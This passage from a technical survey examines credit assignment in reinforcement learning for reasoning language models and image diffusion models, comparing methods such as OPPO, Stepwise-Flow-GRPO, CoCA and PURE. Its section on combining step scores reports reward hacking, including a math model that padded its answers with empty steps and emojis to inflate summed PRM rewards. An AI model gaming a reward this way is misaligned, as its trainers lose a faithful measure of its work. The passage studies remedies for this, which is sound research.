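$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

The starting value $V_0$ comes from the share of correct answers in the group, and each token's credit is $V_{t+1} - V_t$. With exact probabilities, the credits add up to $R - V_0$. These probabilities are unknown, so OPPO replaces the last term with $\log b_t$. This assumes that knowing the answer is like knowing that the attempt will succeed, and that the model's ordinary probabilities are close to those in failed attempts.

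For small changes, a token's credit is about $V_t(1-V_t)\log b_t$. The same log-ratio therefore counts most when success and failure are equally likely, and hardly at all once the answer is almost certainly right or wrong. The table applies both methods to "7 × 2 = 14", using the invented log-ratios as $\log b_t$, a starting chance of 50 per cent and a GRPO advantage of −1:

| Token | Log-ratio | GRPO-λ weight, $\lambda=0.99$ | Chance of success afterwards | OPPO credit |
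|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.30 | −3.94 | 9.1% | −0.409 |
| × 2 | −0.11 | −2.97 | 8.3% | −0.008 |
| = | 0.00 | −1.99 | 8.3% | 0 |
| 14 | +0.10 | −1.00 | 9.0% | +0.008 |

Both methods assign the most blame to "7", but GRPO-λ does so only because "7" comes first. OPPO's credits add up to −0.41 instead of the correct −0.50 because its estimate ends at 9 per cent, when it should end at 0 for a wrong answer.

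The second assumption contributes to such errors. By Bayes' rule, a token's probability given success, divided by its ordinary probability, equals $V_{t+1}/V_t$. This is a ratio of probabilities, but OPPO's formula uses it as a ratio of odds. If a token raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, the ratio is 1.6, and the formula raises the estimate only to 62 per cent. The probability ratio and the odds ratio are nearly equal when success is unlikely.

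OPPO uses only the size of each token's credit and takes the sign from the answer's GRPO advantage, to guard against a misleading signal. Before a final normalisation, every token in a correct answer therefore gets positive credit, including tokens in any bad step that the model later repaired.

With the Qwen3 model, OPPO scored 49.5 per cent on AIME 2024, or 51.3 when a 32-billion-parameter model supplied the log-ratios. Its lead over GRPO grew with answer length. On MATH, OPPO scored 89.2 per cent and GRPO 88.5 on problems with answers of up to 256 tokens, compared with 62.8 and 52.0 on those with answers of more than 1,024 tokens. A version without the running estimate, which used the log-ratios alone, scored 46.5 per cent on AIME 2024, almost exactly the same as GRPO.

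### New information or the same score

One can test whether a token signal contains new information by holding the answers and their final scores fixed and checking what else the signal depends on. GRPO-λ's signal then depends only on the token's position, while RUDDER's also depends on other trajectories. RUDDER's signal contains no further information about the goal, but pooling many final scores can show which steps tend to precede success, as a critic does.

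Implicit process rewards also draw on information already in the language model before it is trained on outcomes. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, choosing a solution at random would have been right about 39 per cent of the time. Choosing the solution with the highest probabilities under the untrained reference model was right 45.8 per cent of the time, and the best trained scorer reached 50.4 per cent. More than half the gain over random choice therefore came from the original model.

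Self-distillation adds the correct answer, which gives more information than a mark of right or wrong. A separate teacher adds knowledge from its own training, and its signal remains useful when every attempt in a group fails. OPPO loses this benefit because it takes its signs from GRPO's advantages, which are all zero when every attempt fails.

Token-level signals that add information beyond the final reward can also change the training objective. Redistributing the reward across tokens while keeping each answer's total the same preserves the ranking of finished answers, although a poor estimate of each token's contribution can still push updates in the wrong direction. Training on a teacher model's probabilities introduces a separate ranking, which can lead the student to solutions it rarely found alone, or to errors that the final reward would have discouraged.

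## Scoring the denoising steps of a diffusion model

A step scorer for text can score a half-written answer directly, but developers train image reward models on finished pictures, so their scores for noisy, half-denoised images mean little. One solution is to train a critic on noisy images, and another is to finish denoising each intermediate image before scoring it. A third approach, which takes less compute, is to predict the finished image from the noisy one and score the prediction.

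### Why layout comes before detail

The noisy image of a flow model is a mixture $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$ of a clean image $x_0$ and random noise $\varepsilon$, where $t$ falls from 1 to 0. Any picture is also a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves carry the layout, such as where the sky ends and the ground begins, and fast waves carry edges and textures. In natural images, the power of a pattern falls with its frequency $k$ roughly as $1/k^\alpha$, while noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

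$$\text{SNR}_t(k) = \Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2\frac{1}{k^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, signal and noise are equally strong at frequency $k$ when $t = 1/(1+k)$. A pattern of frequency 1 emerges from the noise at $t = 0.5$, one of frequency 4 at $t = 0.2$, and one of frequency 9 at $t = 0.1$. The model therefore determines the composition in the early steps and can add fine detail only near the end.

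*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, by Yash Savani and colleagues, argues that when the whole trajectory gets a single score, badly drawn textures can earn credit because the layout is good, and an early mistake earns credit if later steps repair it.

### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

The network of a flow model learns to predict the velocity $\varepsilon - x_0$. Subtracting $t$ times the velocity from the noisy image removes the noise:

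$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image $x_t$, and training with a squared error pushes the network's output towards their average. The formula therefore gives that average, $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, a result called Tweedie's formula. This takes almost no extra compute, because the sampler has already computed the velocity. But an average of many sharp images is blurred, especially in the early steps.

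Savani and colleagues get a sharper prediction by running the ordinary noise-free sampler from $x_t$ to the end in five coarse substeps. For an image with 10 denoising steps, this adds 50 network evaluations, which can run in parallel. In their comparison, two, five and eight substeps performed about equally well, although elsewhere in the paper they say one to three gave a noisier signal.

Let $S_k$ be the score of the image predicted after $k$ of the $K$ denoising steps. $S_0$ is the score predicted from pure noise, and $S_K$ is the score of the finished image. The method credits step $k$ with its gain

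$$g_k = S_k - S_{k-1}$$

It rewards each step's gain in score rather than the score $S_k$ itself, because rewarding $S_k$ would train the model to produce good predictions along the way instead of a good final image. The gains add up to $S_K - S_0$ because the intermediate scores cancel. All images in a group start from the same noise and share $S_0$, so their totals differ only in the final score.

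Suppose an image takes four steps and $S_0$ is 0.40. The second step gives a car the wrong colour and the third corrects it. The finished image scores 0.80, and the average in its group is 0.70. Flow-GRPO, which gives all steps the same credit, assigns each one $0.80 - 0.70 = 0.10$. The average gain in the group is $(0.70 - 0.40)/4 = 0.075$, and the stepwise method subtracts this from each gain. Before division by the standard deviation, the credits are:

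| Step | Score of the predicted image | Gain | Uniform credit | Stepwise credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.225 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.225 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.025 |

Uniform credit makes the mistake in step 2 more likely, while stepwise credit makes it less likely. The stepwise credits add up to 0.10, which is how far the image scored above its group.

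Step 4 improved the image but received slightly negative credit, because the method subtracts the same mean at every step and early gains are usually larger. The shared mean does no harm on average, because it shifts a step's credit by nearly the same amount whichever image the step produces. Subtracting a separate running average for each step made no significant difference. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each step magnified the small, noisy gains of the late steps, which slowed learning, but the final reward was similar.

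### Results with and without guidance

Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 10 denoising steps per image. The rewards came from PickScore and ImageReward, which predict human preferences, and from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. In four combinations of reward and prompt set, the stepwise method learned faster per training step than Flow-GRPO, and in three of them it reached a higher final reward.

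They then tested models trained on PickScore with GenEval, which was not part of the reward. Guidance is a sampling technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With guidance, most of the lead came from counting (0.70 against 0.64) and positions (0.29 against 0.24). This fits the idea that credit for early steps improves composition. But the lead is small, the table gives no margin of error, and there is no lead without guidance. The evidence is stronger for faster learning than for a better final model.

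Stepwise credit also makes each round of training slower. Generating and scoring a batch took 24 seconds instead of 14 with PickScore, and 30 instead of 8 with ImageReward. But the method needed between a third and half as many rounds to reach a given reward, and Savani and colleagues report that it took 20 to 40 per cent less time overall.

Two of their other comparisons show larger gaps. After 400 GPU hours of training directly on GenEval, the stepwise model scored 0.87, which they compare with a score of 0.72 taken from the Flow-GRPO paper. The fully trained model in that paper reached 0.95, so uniform credit can score higher than 0.72. In another test, which rewarded legible text in images, Flow-GRPO's training broke down after about 500 steps while the stepwise method kept improving. Flow-GRPO's developers had trained successfully on a similar task, so the breakdown probably depends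 on the settings.

The paper also changes the sampler. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds slightly too much noise when the steps are large, which lowers image quality and makes the scores less reliable. The new sampler moves from noise level $t$ to the next level $s$ by

$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{s^2 - \sigma^2}\;\hat\varepsilon + \sigma\,\varepsilon'$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\varepsilon'$ is fresh noise. The squares of the two noise coefficients add up to $s^2$, the correct total. Both methods learned faster with this sampler, and the stepwise method kept its lead.

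### When a gain is the right credit

The exact advantage of a step is the change in value, $V(x_k) - V(x_{k-1})$, where $V$ is the expected final score and $x_k$ now denotes the noisy image after $k$ steps. The gain has the same form but replaces $V(x_k)$ with $S_k$, the score of the predicted image. It is therefore a temporal-difference error with $\lambda = 0$, with the reward model as the critic. If $S_k$ always equals $V(x_k)$, the gain equals the exact advantage. Otherwise, errors in the gain can push the update in the wrong direction. A trained critic can correct such errors by learning from actual rewards, but this one cannot.

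Savani and colleagues argue that maximising the gains is equivalent to maximising the final score, because the gains add up to it. This holds for the sum of the gains, but their update credits each step only with its own gain. If step 2 in the example had cleared space for a second object that step 3 then drew, it would have deserved part of the credit for the later rise, but it would still get −0.225. Also crediting each step with all later gains would fix this, but the credit would then be $S_K - S_{k-1}$, the final score minus a baseline, and most of the noise from later steps would return.

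They tested a compromise in which each step also receives later gains, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and found no significant improvement. However, their step numbers count down to zero, so the printed formula, which adds gains from higher-numbered steps, credits each step with earlier gains instead of later ones. If the code followed the formula, the experiment did not test credit for later effects.

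The score of a predicted image and the expected final score can differ even when the prediction is as good as possible. With Tweedie's formula, the program scores an average image instead of averaging the scores of possible images:

$$R\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0) \mid x_t\big]$$

Suppose the prompt asks for one dog, and a certain noisy image is equally likely to lead to a dog on the left or on the right. Every finished image is correct, so the expected score is 1. The average of these images contains two faint dogs, so the predicted score may be 0. When the next step settles the dog's position, the predicted score jumps to 1, and the step receives a large gain although the expected score has not changed.

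The noise-free sampler avoids the double image, but it produces only one of the possible completions. If 70 per cent of random completions show the right number of giraffes, the expected score is 0.7, but the noise-free completion scores either 0 or 1. These errors bias the update unless they cancel over many images, in which case they only add noise.

Tong and colleagues also score noise-free completions, and they treat each one's score as the average score of the random completions from the same state. They point out that the two samplers produce the same distribution of images at each noise level, but that distribution is taken over all starting noises. From a single noisy image, the noise-free sampler gives one result and the random sampler gives many, and the score of the noise-free result may not equal the average score of the random ones.

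These completions are better justified as a measure of progress under a slightly different policy, one that adds no noise after the current step. An accurate noise-free completion measures exactly how good the result will be under that policy, and the gain credits the step for improving it, much as Setlur and colleagues measured progress under a separate prover. The policy is a sensible choice because users normally receive images from the noise-free sampler, although five coarse substeps only approximate that sampler.

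Savani and colleagues also defend their short-sighted credit using submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. A score is monotone if adding an item never lowers it, and submodular if the same item helps less when more items have already been chosen. When a score has both properties, choosing a fixed number of items by always taking the one with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible score. Branislav Kveton and colleagues had earlier extended this kind of guarantee to policy gradients.

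Nobody has shown that image rewards meet the conditions. The score curves in the paper often dip, so the scores are not monotone along every trajectory, though they might be on average. Savani and colleagues cite the smaller gains at later steps as a sign of submodularity, but late steps may simply be less able to change the picture. Submodularity requires that the same change help less when more of the picture is in place. That is hard even to define for a change of layout, which is possible only at the start.

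### Turning points and later effects

Tong and colleagues try to account for a step's later effects with TurningPoint-GRPO. They complete each intermediate image by running the noise-free sampler through all its remaining steps, whereas Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses five substeps. For 10 steps, this takes $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ network evaluations, only slightly more than the 50 in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. Most steps receive their own gain, but a turning point receives the whole change from before the step to the end, $S_K - S_{k-1}$.

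A step is a turning point if the previous step moved the score against the overall trend, this step moves it with the trend, and the net change from the start of this step to the end of the process also follows the trend. In the example with four steps, the overall trend is upwards. The score rises in step 3 after a fall, so this step receives the net gain from its start to the end, $0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35$, instead of its own gain of 0.30. The first step has no predecessor and qualifies if its own change follows the overall trend, so it receives 0.40 instead of 0.20. The other two steps keep −0.15 and +0.05. These rewards add up to 0.65, although the score rose by only 0.40, because the method counts some gains twice.

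The rule never changes the sign of a step's reward, because a turning point's own gain must have the same sign as the later change. The method therefore strengthens the credit for steps whose immediate effect matches the outcome. It does not solve the main problem with short-sighted credit, because a step that lowers the score now but makes a larger rise possible later still receives a negative reward.

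Tong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with groups of 24 images and ran every method themselves with the same set-up. They compared two versions of their method, one of which keeps only turning points where the whole later change exceeds the step's own gain. TempFlow-GRPO took part with its branching but without its new weights:

| | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
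| Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 0.958 | 24.02 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 0.970 | 0.969 | 24.45 |
| TurningPoint-GRPO | 0.971 | 0.972 | 24.73 |
| TurningPoint-GRPO, stricter rule | 0.973 | 0.965 | 24.67 |

On GenEval, uniform credit already came close to the maximum, and the new method's improvement over it is tiny. The improvement is clearer on PickScore, which has no fixed ceiling. Without a KL penalty, the new method took about 700 steps to reach a PickScore that took Flow-GRPO about 2,300, and it was also ahead after equal training time. The comparison does not include a version that uses gains alone, so it doesn't show how much the turning points contributed. They made up only 11 to 16 per cent of the samples at each step.

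Another test varied how many steps add noise and receive training. Using 8 of the 10 steps worked slightly better than using all 10, while using only 4 worked much worse. The last steps matter little for these rewards, but the early ones alone are not enough.

### Sharing out the final reward by similarity

Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, avoid scoring intermediate images altogether. Their method measures how closely the noisy image after each step resembles the finished one, and gives each step a share of the final reward proportional to the increase in similarity. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents. If $m_k$ is the similarity after step $k$, averaged over windows of five steps in practice, the shares are

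$$w_k = \frac{m_k - m_{k-1}}{m_K - m_0}$$

The update credits step $k$ with its own share of the reward plus the shares of all later steps, a total of $R\,(m_K - m_{k-1})/(m_K - m_0)$. If the similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and then 1 over four steps, the update credits them with 100, 56, 22 and 6 per cent of the reward.

CoCA can therefore weight steps differently for each image, but as long as similarity keeps rising, all steps in an image receive credit of the same sign. The credit measures how far a step moved the image towards its finished form, not whether the move improved it. The step that gave the car the wrong colour would still receive positive credit. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not measure cause and effect.

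They also argue that the redistribution leaves the average policy gradient unchanged because the shares add up to 1. But their derivation drops the rewards that came before a step, assuming the step could not have influenced them. CoCA's early rewards contain the final score and depend on the final latent, and later steps influence both. If the update included those earlier rewards, every step would receive the full $R$ again. CoCA therefore learns faster because it changes the relative weight of the steps, not because it divides up the same gradient.

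Liao and colleagues tested CoCA on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 50 denoising steps. On prompts naming 45 animals, it reached an aesthetic score of 7.58, compared with 7.11 for DDPO and 7.30 for TDPO, which adds a critic. Across four rewards, they report that CoCA improved 25 to 100 per cent faster per scored image. Adding it to DanceGRPO raised the training reward only from 37.13 to 37.20 with one reward model, but from 32.47 to 33.84 with two.

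When Liao and colleagues based the weights on the scores of predicted clean images instead of similarity, the aesthetic score fell to 6.68, below DDPO's. They attribute the drop to unreliable scores for early predictions. Savani and colleagues used a newer image model and five substeps, which may explain why predicted images worked for them in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

### Discounting by timestep

Liao and colleagues also tried an even simpler method, a fixed schedule with weights proportional to $(K-k+1)^p$, which favours early steps more strongly as $p$ grows. It did slightly better than equal weights with $p = 0.5$, but worse with $p = 1.5$. CoCA's weights varied widely between prompts, which may be why no fixed schedule worked as well as CoCA.

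*Rhetorical Text-to-Image Generation via Two-layer Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite schedule, which gives later steps more weight. Its system, Rhet2Pix, makes images of figurative language. It multiplies the advantage at each step by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts down from the noisiest step to 1. With 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, the last step would have about 12 times the weight of the first.

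This is ordinary discounting, which gives the least credit to the actions furthest from the final reward. In image generation, however, measurements by He and colleagues and by Savani and colleagues show the largest effects in the early steps, so ordinary discounting gives those steps too little weight. Under either schedule, a good early step gets the same weight as a bad one at the same position, because the weight depends only on position.

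### Dense rewards for models with few steps

Predicted images are more reliable in models designed to work in one to four steps. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained one such model, SD-Turbo, to produce good images whether the user chose one, two, four or eight steps. The image predicted early in a long trajectory approximates what a user would get by stopping there, so its score is part of the goal as well as a guide to the final score. Rewarding $S_k$ itself, which Savani and colleagues avoid, is therefore appropriate here.

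Their method, SDPO, shares only its abbreviation with the self-distillation method. It scores three predicted images per trajectory: the first, the last and the one least similar to both. For the others, it estimates the score as an average of these three, weighted by similarity. It then generates two trajectories, $a$ and $b$, from the same prompt and starting noise, and at each step minimises

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\big(\rho^a - \rho^b\big) - \big(\hat A^a - \hat A^b\big)\Big)^2$$

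Here $\rho$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's, and $\eta$ is a scaling constant. $\hat A$ is the discounted sum of current and later step scores, normalised for that step and prompt. If trajectory $a$ has the higher sum, training raises its probability relative to $b$ by an amount that matches the difference. Another factor gives early steps more weight.

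On new prompts, images made in one step reached an aesthetic score of 7.06, compared with 6.64 for DDPO and 6.06 before training. With eight steps, the scores were 8.16, 6.72 and 5.75. Although the model's early predictions are good, scoring the predicted image at every step worked less well than scoring it at three steps and estimating the other scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct scores fluctuate from step to step and that the averaging smooths them out.

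### Diffusion language models

A partly masked text is as hard to score as a noisy image. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) scores each denoising step using the model's own predictions instead of a reward model. It keeps the predictions for tokens that are still masked, which other training methods discard, then measures how much each step raised the probabilities of the tokens the model eventually chose.

Let $M$ be the set of positions that are still masked after step $k$, and let $C_k$ and $C_{k+1}$ be the average log-probabilities of their final tokens before and after the step. The progress score is

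$$\delta_k = C_{k+1} - C_k$$

Both averages cover the same positions, so the difference comes from the newly revealed tokens. If revealing a plus sign raises the probability of the result "17" from 0.3 to 0.9, and "17" is the only token left, the progress score is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The method compares this score with those of other answers at the same step, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation to get $\bar\delta_k$. Each token fixed in that step then receives the advantage

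$$\hat A\,(1 + 0.1\,\bar\delta_k)$$

where $\hat A$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole answer. With six answers per group, the factor always lies between 0.79 and 1.21, so it can change the size of the credit but not its sign. The score measures how decisive a step was, not whether it was right. In a wrong answer, the step that committed the model most strongly to the error receives more of the blame.

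The experiments added this weighting to three existing training methods for the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA. Recording predictions every four steps or less often added under 1 per cent to training time. On competition problems from MATH-500, with answers of 256 tokens, the accuracy of the method wd1 rose from 36.7 to 39.8 per cent. The higher figure is the best result from six recording intervals, so it overstates the gain. The average over all six was 38.6 per cent, a gain of almost 2 points. For answers of 512 tokens, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

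The largest improvement came on Sudoku, where each filled cell restricts many others. With 512 tokens, the new weights raised the share of empty cells that wd1 filled correctly from 34.6 to 70.9 per cent. The two training curves separated only after about 2,000 steps, so small differences in the updates may have accumulated. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would show how reliable this gain is. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the weights improved two of the methods at every length, but with 128 tokens they lowered GDPO's accuracy from 62.5 to 60.1 per cent.

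## Combining step scores by sum, difference or minimum

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because part of every lap headed towards the goal and earned a reward. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a boat in a racing game kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race.

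Each of the bicycle's rewards was accurate, since it was approaching the goal at that moment, but adding them up was a mistake. Similarly, a scorer may judge every step of a generative model's output correctly, and training can still go wrong because of how the program combines the scores.

### Potential-based shaping

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to four places in a row. Every move between them loses 1 point, and going from the last place to the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back then earn $3 - 2 = 1$ point, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

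Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or 1 without discounting. The theorem states that any policy that is best with the added rewards is also best without them, and vice versa.

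The proof is short. Over a whole trajectory, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no action can change it. Likewise, the value of every action in any later state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. This holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

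Without discounting, the theorem requires that every trajectory eventually ends, that no rewards follow the end, and that the final state has a potential of zero. Generated texts and images always end, but the condition on the final potential is easier to violate, because a step scorer used as $\Phi$ will usually give finished outputs different, nonzero scores.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score highest unless one assumes more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later gave the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

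The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. Klassen notes that learning is easy if the potential equals the value of each state under the best policy, because the remaining value is then zero everywhere. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential in a grid where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time, using the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. However, if the update credits each step with its full return, the potential only subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from that return and acts as a baseline, as the summed gains do in image generation. Shaping changes how credit is divided only in methods that look a few steps ahead.

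### Five filler steps

Suppose that answer A solves a problem in three steps, which a PRM scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Answer B contains the same three steps followed by five filler steps, such as restating the result, which score 0.95 each. These high scores are reasonable if the PRM measures correctness, because restating a correct result is correct. The table shows the total under several rules, with a starting score of 0.5 for the differences:

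| Rule | Answer A | Answer B, 5 fillers | 50 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 7.35 | 50.10 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sum of differences | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sum of differences, verified outcome at the end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The sum of the step scores grows with every filler step, just as the bicycle's reward grew with every lap. The mean has an upper limit but still rises, because the filler steps score higher than the real ones. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, which discourages filler but also long, careful solutions.

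The differences sum to the last score minus the starting score. Answer B still totals 0.05 more than answer A because it ends on a filler scored 0.95, while A ends on a step scored 0.9. This advantage arises because the scorer violates the condition that the final potential be zero. The developer can remove it by replacing the last score with the verified outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then totals $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ if it is right and $-0.5$ if it is wrong, however many fillers it contains. In image generation, the last score is already the final reward, so this problem does not arise.

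The minimum ignores the fillers altogether. It gives the model no reason to add them, but no reason to leave them out either.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a model learned to produce filler steps during training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels. The model received 5 points for a correct final answer, plus the PRM's score for every step.

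The model's answers grew longer and split into many tiny steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96) without doing either. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave most of these low scores of 0.12 to 0.20, which was roughly right, but every score above zero added to the sum, so the model was rewarded for writing more useless steps. The whole answer earned 146 points.

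Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Here $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. With $\eta = 0.85$, the fillers in answer B receive a reward of 0, and an emoji scored 0.13 receives $-0.72$. No step can receive a positive reward, so the model cannot increase its total step reward by adding steps. But it can avoid negative rewards by writing fewer steps, and only the reward for the final answer discourages this.

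The other remedy, Delta, resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts the score of the next step instead of the previous one. For an answer of $K$ steps,

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K\end{cases}$$

The last step's score is left out because the reward for the final answer already covers that step. The rewards from any earlier step $k$ onwards add up to $p_k$. Over the whole answer, they add up to the first step's score, which is 0.9 for both A and B, so fillers no longer raise the total.

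The shaping theorem does not apply to Delta, because the reward for one step depends on the step after it. The update credits step $k$ with $p_k$ plus the final reward and leaves out the rewards for earlier steps. But the reward for step $k-1$ contains $-p_k$, which step $k$ influences. If the update included that reward, $p_k$ would cancel for every step except the first. Delta therefore trains each step partly on its own score. If a filler step would score 0.95 and a necessary calculation 0.8, the update gives the filler 0.15 more credit, unless the filler harms the final answer.

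The team trained the model for five epochs, or passes through the problems, and tested it on MATH:

| Reward in addition to the final reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| Sum of step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

The untrained model solved 24.9 per cent, so the summed scores had cut its accuracy by more than half within one epoch. The remedies prevented this loss but added less than one point to the accuracy achieved with the final reward alone. Differences were similarly small for stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached 83.4 per cent with the combined remedy and 83.2 with the final reward alone. For Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the figures were 76.0 and 76.4. Accuracy improved more consistently, by one or two points, when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable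 token.

### PURE's minimum rule

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished answers often rank each answer by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, carried this rule over to training. They argue that summation is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and their method, PURE, replaces the sum of later rewards with their minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps, the return is

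$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Combining step scores by minimum gives the lowest score to every step up to the worst one, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing. The return stays within the range of a single score, whereas a sum grows with the number of steps.

Ordinary training code adds rewards up, so PURE changes the rewards instead of the code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

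$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score and the rewards for all other steps approach zero, so the sum of the rewards approaches the minimum step score.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an answer about rotating a complex number. Its first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The scores below follow from the returns they report, and the last column uses $T = 1$:

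| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with PURE's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With a sum, training makes the planning steps more likely even though the answer is wrong, and makes all the calculations less likely. PURE's weights make every step less likely, with the largest reduction for step 5, the first mistake.

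In training, PURE used $T = 0.1$, which only approximates a minimum. The approximation is close when an answer contains a clearly bad step, but the rule behaves more like a mean when all the scores are similar. With these weights, answer A from the filler example totals 0.84 instead of 0.80. Adding five filler steps raises the total to 0.88 and adding fifty raises it to 0.94, so part of the incentive to pad good answers returns.

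### PURE's results

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. For each model, they compared three kinds of reward. One used only the PRM, another checked only the final answers, and the third used the PRM on all problems but also checked the final answers on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

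| Model | Before training | PRM only | Final answers only | PRM and 10% of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

When step scores were summed instead of combined by taking the minimum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, with or without the checked answers. By step 80 its average had fallen to around 30 per cent, well below where it started. With the minimum, the runs that used the PRM took about 30 per cent as many training steps as the final-answer runs to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark. This comparison excludes the computation needed to run the PRM.

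The best result, 53.3 per cent, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 questions, the model scored 82.5 per cent when trained with the mixed reward and 60.0 with the final-answer reward, a difference of nine questions. On the other four benchmarks together, the lead was less than one point. The mixed reward also led to higher scores for the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for how much.

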